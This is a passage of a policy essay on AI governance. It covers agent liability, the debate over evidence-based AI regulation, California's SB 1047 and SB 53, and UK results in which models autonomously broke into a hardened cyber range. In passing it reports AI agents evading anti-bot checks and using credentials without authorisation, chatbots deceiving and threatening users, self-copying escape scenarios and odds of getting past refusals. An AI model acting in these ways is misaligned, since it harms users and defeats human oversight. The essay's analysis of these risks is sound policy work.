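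A frontier-risk researcher would be more interested in what the agent does when something gets in its way. *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says* (Farrar, 2026) mentions Chinese-made agents that tried to get round websites' anti-bot checks and used security credentials without authorisation. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the safety organisation Apollo Research, grades such events by severity and persistence. A *deviation* causes limited harm or inconvenience, while a *bounded loss of control* does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain.

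| | Starting from rights and power | Starting from frontier risk |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the agent act for its user, and who is liable if it does not? | Could the agent escape human control, and how much harm could it do? |
| Evidence | Its choices when the user's and provider's interests differ; contracts and court cases | Tests of hacking, deception and resistance to shutdown |
| Typical failure | A million customers each pay £20 too much | The agent copies itself to outside computers and nobody can remove it |
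| Possible remedy | A legal duty of loyalty; compensation; freedom to change provider | Restricted access; monitoring; holding back the model |

The overcharging would cost customers £20 million, though no single incident would be serious enough to set off an alarm. An escape might never happen, but if it did, compensation would be of little use. Joseph's work on limiting agents' independence is useful for both problems.

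Liability is harder to assign when an agent has no obvious owner. *What happens if an AI agent goes rogue and causes harm?* (Roden, 2026) reports that Joseph, a Harvard Law School lecturer, suggests courts look to the law on dogs and other animals. At common law, someone who keeps a wolf is generally liable for the harm it does even if he was careful, while a dog's owner is often liable only if he was careless or knew the dog was dangerous. A court could treat a powerful agent like the wolf. But Joseph expects that nobody will control or answer for many agents, and notes that harm may come from swarms of agents that are each fairly harmless.

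### The objection from technical failure

Critics of the Harvard approach can fairly say that better institutions do not solve the problem of losing control of an AI system. Engineers could lose control even if nobody abused any power. A publicly owned laboratory with an elected board and no competitors might still train a model that pursued the wrong goals and hid the fact, and the board might not know how to correct it.

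Joseph accepts much of the premise. He told Farrar that AI systems may not remain under collective human control, partly because competition encourages haste and partly because training a frontier model is more like steering the growth of an organism than building a machine. But to shut down a rogue agent, he argues, people would have to trace the harm to it, find the hardware and whoever is responsible for it, and be able to force a shutdown. An agent running in a foreign data centre, or on thousands of hijacked computers, could prevent any of these steps. Treaties, registries and police powers would then matter as much as engineering.

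This reply is strong on containing a failure but weaker on preventing one. Alexander Pascal, the Berkman Klein Center's executive director, argued in an interview with Farrar, *Harvard Expert* (2026), that policymakers do not need a deep technical understanding of AI to regulate it. They may not need it to decide what the public should be protected from, but the licensing body that Allen and colleagues propose would have to decide whether a particular model was safe to release. To do that, it would need the tests that researchers at Oxford and elsewhere describe as unfinished.

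Deciding who should run the tests is also a question about power. *Who's in charge here?* (Simon, 2026) describes a Berkman Klein panel at which Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face warned against letting only a fixed set of organisations evaluate models. He wanted the public to be able to report faults, as they do with software. That would probably catch problems that specialists had not thought of, though few members of the public could safely check whether a model helps to design a virus.

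### Present and future harms

Frontier researchers have critics too, who say they draw attention away from people AI is already harming. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other critics of large language models replied that the March 2023 letter calling for a pause dwelt on imaginary dangers and ignored exploited workers, concentrated power and the spread of biased text. Pascal makes a milder version of this criticism. He considers catastrophic risk serious but thinks it gets a "disproportionate" share of policy attention, when most people will encounter AI in banking, health care, education and work.

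Allen and colleagues call the choice between present and future harms a false dichotomy. They see it as a problem of organisation, which governments can solve by leaving present harms to existing agencies and having a new body oversee emerging abilities. Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had argued in 2019, in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, that researchers working on near-term and long-term concerns needed each other. For example, a hospital may struggle to explain a diagnostic program's errors, and the same problem could be far more dangerous in a system that controls a power grid.

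The organisational answer works only if there is enough money and expertise for both. Allen and colleagues say that existing agencies need more technical staff, and a new regulator would recruit from the same small pool. An engineer testing a model for biological risks would not be available to audit a welfare program. However, much of the money for frontier research comes from donors mainly concerned with catastrophe, who might never have paid for the audit.

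The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the charge in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, people who read about existential risk became more worried about it but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. Participants remained more concerned about the immediate harms. This is good evidence against the claim that the public can worry about only one kind of harm at a time. The experiments did not test whether legislators, who have a limited number of hearings and bills, drop one subject when they take up the other.

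## Whether regulation should wait for evidence

Legislators have to decide how much evidence they need before they regulate AI. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable damage. Several members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that there was little scientific evidence of such harm. He vetoed the bill that September, saying that California's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science".

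Supporters of the bill could answer that the state would then be waiting for the disaster it wanted to prevent. Academics have since argued at length about *evidence-based AI policy*, the view that AI rules should be based on scientific evidence about harms and remedies, and should help produce that evidence. Its best-known advocates include researchers at Stanford, Princeton and Berkeley.

### The case for evidence-based policy

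Bommasani, Arora and colleagues set out the position in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science* in July 2025. Its 20 authors include Arvind Narayanan of Princeton and Scott Singer, who is affiliated with Oxford's AI Governance Initiative and a think tank.

Bommasani and colleagues start from the premise that policy should rest on scientific understanding, but acknowledge that fields disagree about what this means. Health officials usually want randomised trials or observational data, while economists also accept theory and forecasts. AI policy has no settled standard of evidence, and no established system for grading studies such as health agencies use. They call for credible, actionable evidence and recommend focusing on marginal risk, meaning the risk AI adds beyond that of existing technologies.

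The next premise, based on an international review led by Yoshua Bengio, is that the evidence is stronger for some harms than for others. The review found that AI already causes harm through scams, sexual images made without consent, child sexual abuse material, unreliable answers, bias and violations of privacy. It found only partial evidence for mass job losses, AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and experts made very different predictions about them.

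Governments that regulate early may write useless or unnecessary rules, while those that wait may leave people unprotected. Bommasani and colleagues argue that governments can influence how quickly the evidence arrives. They recommend compulsory disclosure of companies' safety practices, incentives for testing models before release, monitoring of harm after release, and legal protection for outside researchers. A researcher who tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards, to find out how easily a criminal could do it, usually breaks the company's terms of service and risks a ban or a lawsuit.

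A government can justify some measures, such as checks on orders for biological materials and better software security, before anyone knows how much AI adds to the danger, because they would reduce dangers that exist even without AI.

The article is least helpful on what governments should do once they have the evidence. It recommends *if-then protocols*, in which a government decides in advance which finding will trigger which response, but leaves the details to future work. It explains how to gather evidence about a dangerous model, but not how much evidence would justify blocking the model's release.

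### The case against a high standard of proof

The main critique is *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell. Two of them work at MIT and the third at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. The paper came out in February 2025, so it responds to an earlier version of the argument, which 17 of the 20 *Science* authors had put online in 2024. In that version, they called for risks to meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments made heavy policy commitments.

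Casper and colleagues accept evidence in principle, but they argue that the existing evidence is a biased sample, partly because companies hold much of it and choose what to release. In February 2023, for example, users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot found that it sometimes deceived and threatened them. Microsoft fixed the faults but never published a report on their causes, so other developers learned little from them.

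Independent researchers also have biases. They tend to study what they can measure easily, such as whether a model will insult an ethnic group, and may miss the subtler associations it makes between that group and certain words or ideas. Western work on fairness has concentrated on race and gender, so it is a poor guide to caste problems in India. Even a good safety record can mislead, as it did with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which completed nine missions before it was destroyed on its tenth.

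Industries have also exploited the demand for proof. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence", and in 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called climate science too uncertain to justify drastic measures. Casper and colleagues print these statements beside a passage from the congressional letter against SB 1047 and ask readers to guess which is which.

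The comparison with tobacco is clever but imperfect. After the US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer, the industry was disputing evidence that already existed, whereas much of the evidence on an AI-assisted pandemic is missing. The ozone layer is a closer precedent, because scientists predicted the damage before they detected it, and the prediction led them to look for it.

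The most useful part of the critique is its distinction between two kinds of rule. *Substantive regulation* limits what developers can do with their systems, for example by banning the release of certain models. *Process regulation* sets procedures they must follow, such as testing models and keeping records. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt a process rule, which would help to produce the missing evidence.

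They propose 15 such rules. The table groups them and compares them with the recommendations in *Science*.

| Proposed rules | Counterpart in the *Science* article |
|---|---|
| A public institute to study and test AI | Support for the existing institutes |
| Registration of frontier models; basic facts about each model and its intended behaviour; reports on computing power | None for registration or computing power |
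| Internal risk assessments; independent assessments; plans to reduce risks | Incentives for testing; compulsory disclosure of safety practices |
| Monitoring after release; reports of serious incidents | Support for both |
| Documents on security; documents on shutdown procedures | No separate proposal |
| Access to all these documents for the public and officials; power for courts to compare developers' documents | Support for public disclosure; nothing on courts |
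| Labels on AI-generated content; protection for whistleblowers | None |

Most of the rules concern documents because companies have reasons not to write dangers down. Lawyers warn that an engineer's email about a possible defect may later help the other side in court. If every developer had to keep records of possible dangers, and judges could compare them, the company with the fewest records would be in the weakest position.

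By the time the *Science* article appeared, the two groups agreed on the need for more testing, disclosure and monitoring, and both cited tobacco and fossil fuels as warnings. The article no longer included the sentence about a high evidentiary standard. Casper and colleagues had also complained that five of the 2024 version's authors, including a vice-president of Meta, had not disclosed business interests, and the *Science* article lists its authors' outside roles. Casper and colleagues thank Bommasani for discussing their paper with them, but this does not show that they persuaded him to change his own.

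The remaining disagreement is mainly about compulsion. Bommasani and colleagues would encourage developers to test their models, while their critics would allow governments to require it. Casper and colleagues consider the cost of mistakenly registering a few harmless models "practically negligible". That is plausible for a registration form but less so for independent assessments, which could delay a release for months if there were too few qualified assessors.

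### When a rule is worth adopting early

Suppose a state is considering two rules against AI-assisted hacking. One would make developers report serious incidents, and the other would make them obtain a licence before each release. Nobody knows whether the danger is real, but the state's advisers put the chance at 30%. If the state has to decide on today's evidence, a rule is worth adopting when

*p* × *B* > *C*,

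where *p* is the probability that the danger is real, *B* is the harm the rule would then prevent each year, and *C* is its annual cost. All the figures are invented.

| | Reporting | Licensing |
|---|---|---|
| Annual cost (*C*) | $20 million | $600 million |
| Harm prevented each year if the danger is real (*B*) | $100 million | $700 million |
| Expected harm prevented at *p* = 30% | $30 million | $210 million |
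| Expected annual gain or loss | $10 million gain | $390 million loss |
| Lowest *p* that justifies the rule | 20% | 86% |

The state should adopt the reporting rule now and wait for better evidence before it introduces licensing.

Waiting can be better than adopting even a cheap rule if the state could not repeal it later. Suppose research will show within two years whether the danger is real, whether or not the state adopts the reporting rule. Over ten years, adopting the rule now and repealing it if the danger is not real gives an expected gain of $212 million, compared with $192 million for waiting two years and then deciding. Adopting the rule now and keeping it for all ten years gives only $100 million, because the state will probably spend the last eight paying for reports it does not need. Giving the rule an expiry date would avoid this problem.

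The reports may also help the state settle the question sooner. If they cut the time needed from four years to two, the state could introduce licensing two years earlier. That would be worth $200 million if the danger were real, or $60 million on average, while two years of reporting would cost $40 million. The rule would therefore pay for itself even if it never prevented an attack directly. This is essentially the argument in both papers for policies that generate evidence.

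Including a possible catastrophe changes the result for licensing. Suppose that, if the danger is real, there is a 1% chance each year of a $300 billion disaster that licensing would prevent. This adds $3 billion a year to *B*, which makes licensing worth adopting if the probability that the danger is real is above about 16%. But the decision now depends mostly on the 1%, which nobody can measure. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote in *AI Snake Oil* (2024) that estimates of the probability of such risks are not meaningful, because there are no past data to calibrate them. However, leaving the disaster out of the calculation is no more neutral, because it has the same effect as setting its probability to zero.

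### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that do not depend on this number. Their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society slowly. Factory owners took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they had to redesign their buildings and how people worked in them. They expect similar delays between a new AI method, the products companies build with it and its widespread use, so governments should have time to notice problems and respond.

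They distinguish two strategies. *Nonproliferation* keeps powerful models in a few hands, perhaps by licensing developers or prohibiting open weights. *Resilience* helps society withstand and recover from harm, whoever has the models. A restriction works only if nearly every capable developer obeys it, which becomes harder to ensure as training gets cheaper. It also makes society depend on a few companies, so a theft or mistake at one could affect everybody. A good email filter, by contrast, can stop a fraudulent message no matter which model or person wrote it. The two researchers also favour incident reporting, transparency and protection for whistleblowers, which overlap with Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell's list.

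Resilience has two weaknesses. First, nobody can recover from extinction, and recovering from an engineered pandemic would not bring back the people it killed. Second, the strategy depends on institutions that the essay describes as slow to change. A water company may take years to replace old software, while a criminal can switch to a better model in an afternoon. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre made a similar point in September 2026, when he said that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers.

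Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject with Rishi Bommasani in November 2026. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), they announce a non-profit research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. They place themselves between people who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle and people who want technology to fit existing institutions. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of human and organisational change will limit its effects.

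AI may soon find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues want to study whether drug testing could safely be made faster, rather than assume that the delay will disappear or that it is unavoidable.

Kapoor and colleagues have changed their tone more than their policy. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and write that resilience "must become central". They now also plan to test whether AI can automate AI research, which might shorten the time they are counting on. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that frontier agents had written. They acknowledge rapid progress on tasks whose answers are easy to check, and intend to repeat the tests as models improve.

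### From a veto to SB 53

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked three academics to help the state find a better approach. They were Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford HAI and a founder of the company World Labs; Jennifer Chayes, dean of computing at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court who led the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* came out in June 2025, a month before the *Science* article, and has much in common with it. Bommasani and Singer were the report's lead writers, and Anka Reuel and Harvard's Jonathan Zittrain also contributed, so the report brought together people from several of the camps.

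The report takes a broader view of evidence than Newsom's veto message might suggest. It accepts simulations, adversarial testing and the history of other industries as well as observed harm, and notes that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know it would be destructive. It did not endorse any bill, but Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, used its recommendations to expand a new bill, SB 53. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026.

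| Recommendation in the report | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|
| Publish information about safety practices | Large developers publish a safety framework and follow it; developers publish a report with each new frontier model |
| Have outsiders assess risks | Large developers disclose how far outside evaluators took part, but need not hire any |
| Protect independent researchers from legal action | Nothing |
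| Protect whistleblowers | Protection for employees who work on serious safety risks |
| Report harmful incidents | Reports to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| Avoid relying on computing power alone to decide who is covered | A threshold of 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties for companies whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million |

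SB 53 is almost entirely process regulation. It dropped the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, and developers may set their own limits as long as they keep to what they have published. An earlier draft required annual outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. Without audits or protections for researchers, the state gets most of its evidence from the companies themselves, and selective disclosure is one of the biases Casper and colleagues warned about.

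### The hardest cyber range

The *Science* article found only partial evidence for some dangers, including hacking. The evidence on hacking is now much stronger. On 1 December 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, its hardest *cyber range*, a simulated network on which testers can safely stage attacks. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A model had first completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network only that April.

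The designers of Zero Energy had not deliberately left a way in. The models began with access to the network but no passwords for its main systems, and had to take control of the research section. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes how the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The security company Irregular also found a large but less complete improvement when it tested the models on real software and hardware. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the top "Elite" category.

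A legislature that asked in April for proof that AI could break into a hardened network would have had it by December, sooner than many bills become law. The result makes early process rules easier to defend, but it doesn't settle the case for licensing. Even if it raised the advisers' estimate in the invented example from 30% to 60%, licensing would prevent an expected $420 million of harm a year, excluding any catastrophe, and would still cost $600 million.

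The institute switched off the safeguards, so the test measured what the models could do rather than what the public could get them to do. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to get round its cyber safeguards in the company's own tests. If each attempt were independent, a user would have about an even chance of getting past them at least once in eight tries, but a long attack would need the model's help many times. Zorz also notes that the institute did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. The result is therefore not an estimate of marginal risk.

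The biggest gap is that no security team, human or AI, was watching the network for intruders, although its computers had automated protection. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than the designers intended, much as a configuration mistake had contributed to the PyPI incident. Some Windows protections were off, and the network was smaller and simpler than most real ones. Other limits may have held the models back, since the institute thinks better supporting software, larger budgets or human guidance could improve their results.

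An exercise with human attackers shows how much a security team can matter. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency staged attacks on two organisations that run critical infrastructure, and only one security team detected and contained the first intrusion, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026). IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) reports that this team disconnected the affected machines within 2 to 20 minutes and that nobody responded at the other organisation. An AI that needs 15 hours would give an alert team plenty of chances to stop it. But the agency's attackers eventually took over the Windows domain at both organisations, so catching the first intrusion may not be enough to stop an attack. The institute could test this by running Zero Energy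 again with defenders and counting how often they stop the model before it reaches its goal.

Evidence from real attacks has arrived more slowly. On 3 November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen attacks rise to match the surge in newly discovered software flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The increase had apparently been under way for weeks before officials could confirm it. A government that waits for confirmed harm has to allow for this delay as well as the time it takes to pass a law.

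These attacks mostly support the argument for resilience. The NCSC said they exploited no new kinds of weakness and were noisy enough to detect easily, though future tools might be stealthier. Ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Many attackers used cheap open models or bought access from illegal resellers, so safety frameworks like those SB 53 requires of large developers would do little to stop them. But the victims could have taken these precautions years earlier and had not.

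## What publication records show about the change in research

University centres report far more work on frontier risk than they did in 2022, but some of it may be older research with a new label. A computer scientist who fooled image classifiers with distorted pictures in 2019 probably called her work machine learning or security, but by 2024 she could have called a very similar experiment AI safety. Publication records provide a partial check, because abstracts usually describe what the researchers did, whatever their centre calls its programme.

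### How fast safety research grew

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers, based only on their titles and abstracts. The papers came from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics, held between 2020 and 2025. *Safety* meant aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems to prevent misuse, loss of control or catastrophe, and *ethics* meant harms to people such as discrimination and lost privacy. Work on the reliability of narrower systems had its own class, so research on distorted pictures would not count as safety.

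The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of all papers) to 160 in 2023 (1.5%) and 580 in 2024 (4.0%). In 2025 it reached 1,282 (6.4%), passing the 1,213 papers on ethics. The ethics share of all papers stayed fairly steady over the period. If authors had mostly relabelled ethics papers as safety papers, that share should have fallen sharply, so such relabelling probably explains little of the growth.

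Relabelling of existing work is harder to rule out in technical research. A researcher who studies how to trick chatbots can add a sentence about catastrophic misuse to her abstract, and a classifier may then count the paper as safety research even though her experiments have not changed.

The growth was also mostly in subjects that governance centres seldom study. Interpretability, attacks on models to find their faults, and training models to behave as intended made up 72% of the safety papers. Only 28 of the 2,182 dealt mainly with biological risk, tests of dangerous capabilities, scheming and deception, or methods of controlling untrustworthy models. These subjects include some of the main dangers covered in companies' safety policies, but much of the research on them appears in reports and preprints that conference counts leave out.

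Silva and Oduro use the same data to argue that the field has defined safety so as to exclude racism. Only eight safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. This is partly because the definitions put most research on social bias under ethics. But Silva and Oduro also checked all 254 papers that focused on race, whichever class they were in, and found that only three described racial harm in the language of safety.

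### Safety's share of all AI research

Researchers published about 56,000 English-language articles on AI safety between 2019 and 2024, judging by the country figures in *AI safety*, a page from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO). American authors, for example, contributed to 11,829 articles, or 21% of the total. ETO's figures for AI as a whole imply about 1.84 million articles, so about 3% of AI articles were on safety.

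| Source | Literature | Period | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | English-language AI articles, broad definition | 2019–2024 | About 3% |
| Silva and Oduro | Ten conferences, narrow definition | 2025 | 6.4% |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | Two machine-learning conferences, narrow definition | 2026 | 8.3% |

The last figure comes from *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 survey posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. It covers three leading machine-learning conferences starting in 2019, when safety's share was 0.3%. The 2026 data are incomplete because one of the conferences had not yet taken place that year.

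ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* gave an earlier estimate of about 2% for 2018 to 2023. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* describes improvements to the underlying database since then, so the rise to 3% may not all be growth.

The definitions differ even more than the percentages. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* defines safety research as work that tries to make AI systems do their intended jobs with few harmful side effects. This includes work on biased systems and on self-driving cars that fail in bad weather. The definition normally excludes research agendas, and public policy research is less likely to qualify. A paper on correcting a biased hiring program could count, but Oxford's agenda for frontier risk management probably would not.

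Universities appear to produce most of this literature, although ETO ranks individual organisations and gives no total for universities. Eight of the ten organisations with the most safety articles are universities or public research institutes, led by Carnegie Mellon with 646 and Tsinghua with 588. The ten most active companies contributed to at most 1,787 articles, about 3% of the total. Universities' exact share cannot be calculated from these figures because smaller companies and government laboratories wrote some of the rest, and some articles lack information about their authors' employers.

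### Who works with whom

A larger literature could still come from the same people giving their work a new name. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined who writes papers together. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. A language model then removed papers not mainly about either subject, leaving 6,442.

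A paper counted as pure safety if its abstract matched only safety keywords, pure ethics if it matched only ethics keywords, and mixed if it matched both. For example, an abstract that mentioned red teaming, jailbreaking and racial bias matched two safety keywords and one ethics keyword, so the paper counted as mixed. There were 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and 609 mixed ones.

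This rule can misclassify papers. For example, "explainability" is a safety keyword, so a study of how banks explain loan refusals to applicants could count as pure safety.

Roytburg and Miller studied collaboration among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same group, more than expected by chance. Roytburg and Miller concluded that the connection between safety and ethics research was fragile because the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors linking researchers in the two fields.

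Most of the concentration reflects how AI researchers collaborate in general, which weakens the evidence for fragility. When Roytburg and Miller assigned the safety and ethics labels at random, the best-connected 1% of researchers still lay on 52.9% of the chains. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected, compared with 21.5% expected by chance, but the share was even lower for pairs of ethics researchers, at 15.0%.

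Roytburg and Miller's study cannot show whether anyone changed subject, because it classified each author by all of their papers over the whole period. It classified 51% of the authors in the network as mixed. Someone who moved from fairness to frontier safety in 2023 would look the same as someone who had always worked on both. The study gives no results for individual centres, and it leaves out journals, preprints and two of the largest conferences of 2025.

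### Whether the two fields discuss each other

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, studied what safety and ethics researchers write about each other in their papers. They sorted 3,555 papers, collected up to July 2025, by origin rather than content, which gave 1,775 on ethics and 1,780 on safety. They counted every paper from two ethics conferences as ethics. The safety papers came from an earlier collection and from a list of organisations and researchers, including the Future of Humanity Institute, Cambridge's CSER, Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative.

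The collection is a poor test of relabelling because even if CSER had switched from existential risk to fairness, its papers would still have come from a safety organisation.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to score each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it discussed the other field and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. They then sorted the papers into four groups.

| Group | What the papers do | Number |
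|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Neither discuss the other field in depth nor combine the two | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Combine some concerns without discussing the tensions | 72 |
| Critical bridging | Discuss the tensions and combine concerns | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | Criticise the other field without combining concerns | 32 |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged. They describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions, but their scoring also includes papers whose authors had no reason to mention ethics, such as a paper on noisy training data, so the figure is not evidence of widespread hostility. A quarter of the ethics papers and 40% of the safety papers referred to the other field at least once.

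The scores are uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves, and their agreement with the model was at first only 0.48 for discussion and 0.38 for combination, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the later figures are not an independent check.

The wording of safety and ethics papers has become more similar over time, mainly because safety papers have moved closer to ethics papers. Safety researchers may have taken up questions about people and institutions, or they may be describing the same work differently. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that AI writing tools may also be making all papers sound alike.

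### What two centres published

The centres' own publication lists are a more direct source. A publication counts as frontier-risk work in the table if its title or stated subject mentions frontier, advanced or general-purpose AI, artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI safety, or catastrophic or existential risk from AI. The Cambridge figures come from a report by CSER (2022) and the Oxford figures from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Publications*.

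| Centre | Period | Publications | Frontier-risk work |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSER, Cambridge | May–September 2021 | 12 | 0 |
| AI Governance Initiative, Oxford | 2024 | 10 | 1 |
| AI Governance Initiative, Oxford | 2025 | 23 | 12 |
| AI Governance Initiative, Oxford | January–9 November 2026 | 12 | 3 |

These figures do not show that either centre changed its research. They cover five months at one centre and almost three years at the other, and Oxford's initiative did not exist in 2021. The rule is also more likely to include recent papers, because few people used the term "frontier AI" before 2023.

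CSER's twelve papers in 2021 included four on AI, about benchmarks, regulation, farming in India and how governments could monitor AI development. The others covered subjects such as volcanoes, climate reports and population ethics. The paper on monitoring, listed on CSER's *Media coverage* page as *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, addresses a question that frontier researchers are still working on, but it fails the test because its title contains none of the required words.

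The same problem affects Oxford. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* both fail the test, although the initiative's researchers consider them central to frontier governance. A looser rule that also counted papers on controlling computing power, testing and interpreting models, and government safety institutes would raise Oxford's three-year total from 16 of 45 papers to about 28. The apparent jump in 2025 and fall in 2026 may therefore reflect little more than how authors worded their titles.

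Other centres use different words for much the same systems. Stanford HAI's *Policy Publications* page includes a January 2024 brief, *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning*. The brief is about the safety of powerful general-purpose models, but it would not count either.

### New questions, new names and new staff

Individual cases are more informative than these counts. Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity went from studying how organisations apply ethical principles for AI in 2020 to recommending thresholds for intolerable risk in 2025. Where to set those thresholds is a new question for the centre and requires different evidence.

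Some research questions are new because they concern new technology. In July 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, a paper on whether the reasoning that language models write out before they answer explains their behaviour. Researchers had little reason to ask this before 2022, when they began routinely prompting models to produce such reasoning.

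Stanford's concern with misuse predates the US government's phrase "dual-use foundation models". Its Center for Research on Foundation Models listed misuse among the risks it would study when it opened in 2021. In September 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Regulation, Policy, Governance* page, Rishi Bommasani, Percy Liang and three colleagues commented on the US AI Safety Institute's draft guidance on limiting the misuse of dual-use foundation models.

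Technical AI governance is partly a new field and partly a new name for older work. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Technical AI Governance* page calls it an "emerging field", and some of its problems, such as verifying the training of a frontier model, could not arise before such models existed. But arms inspectors had already worked for decades on the similar problem of checking a nuclear warhead without learning its design.

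Josh Joseph at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center is the best example of a new staff member bringing research questions to a centre. He was describing projects on AI agents within months of his appointment in 2025. Even this case is uncertain, because he had already taught the course on agents with the centre's faculty director, who may have hired him to pursue an interest they shared.

New staff can also adopt a centre's existing questions. Rivka Mitchell, who joined the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative as a postdoctoral researcher in 2025, had studied random processes on graphs, a branch of probability theory. She brought the initiative new mathematical skills, but it had already chosen technical governance as a subject.

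Across machine learning, most of the growth in safety papers has come from outside the established safety organisations. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* linked five of the nine safety papers in 2019 to a safety organisation or funder on its list, but only 150 of 954 in 2026. It estimates that it missed about a tenth of the links to organisations, too few to change this conclusion. The other 804 papers could be by newcomers, by established researchers who had changed subject, or by people whose usual work now counts as safety. Finding out would require following the same researchers from before 2023 to the present and reading their work.

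## How philanthropic grants affected the choice of questions

A donor can change what a centre studies without persuading any researcher to change topic. If two of a centre's ten researchers work on severe AI risks and a donor pays for ten more who already study the subject, the share working on it rises from 20% to 60%. The share would also reach 60% if the donor instead offered the existing staff money for such work and four of them switched. The centre's list of publications might look similar in both cases.

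How far readers should trust the choice of questions depends partly on whether donors funded researchers who already shared their views or researchers changed topics to get funding. Funding like-minded researchers gives one view more weight in universities, but those researchers hold it anyway. Those who change topics for the money may privately think something else matters more. Three questions help to distinguish the two effects, although the answers can mislead.

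| Question | What a "yes" suggests | Why it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Did the work exist before the grant? | The donor chose people who were already doing it | The same donor may have paid for it earlier by another route |
| Did the donor name the subject? | The donor's preferences could have shaped the work | Donors often repeat what applicants have proposed |
| Did centres without the money take up the same questions? | Researchers would have asked them anyway | These centres may have followed the funded ones |

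### Oxford's technical programme

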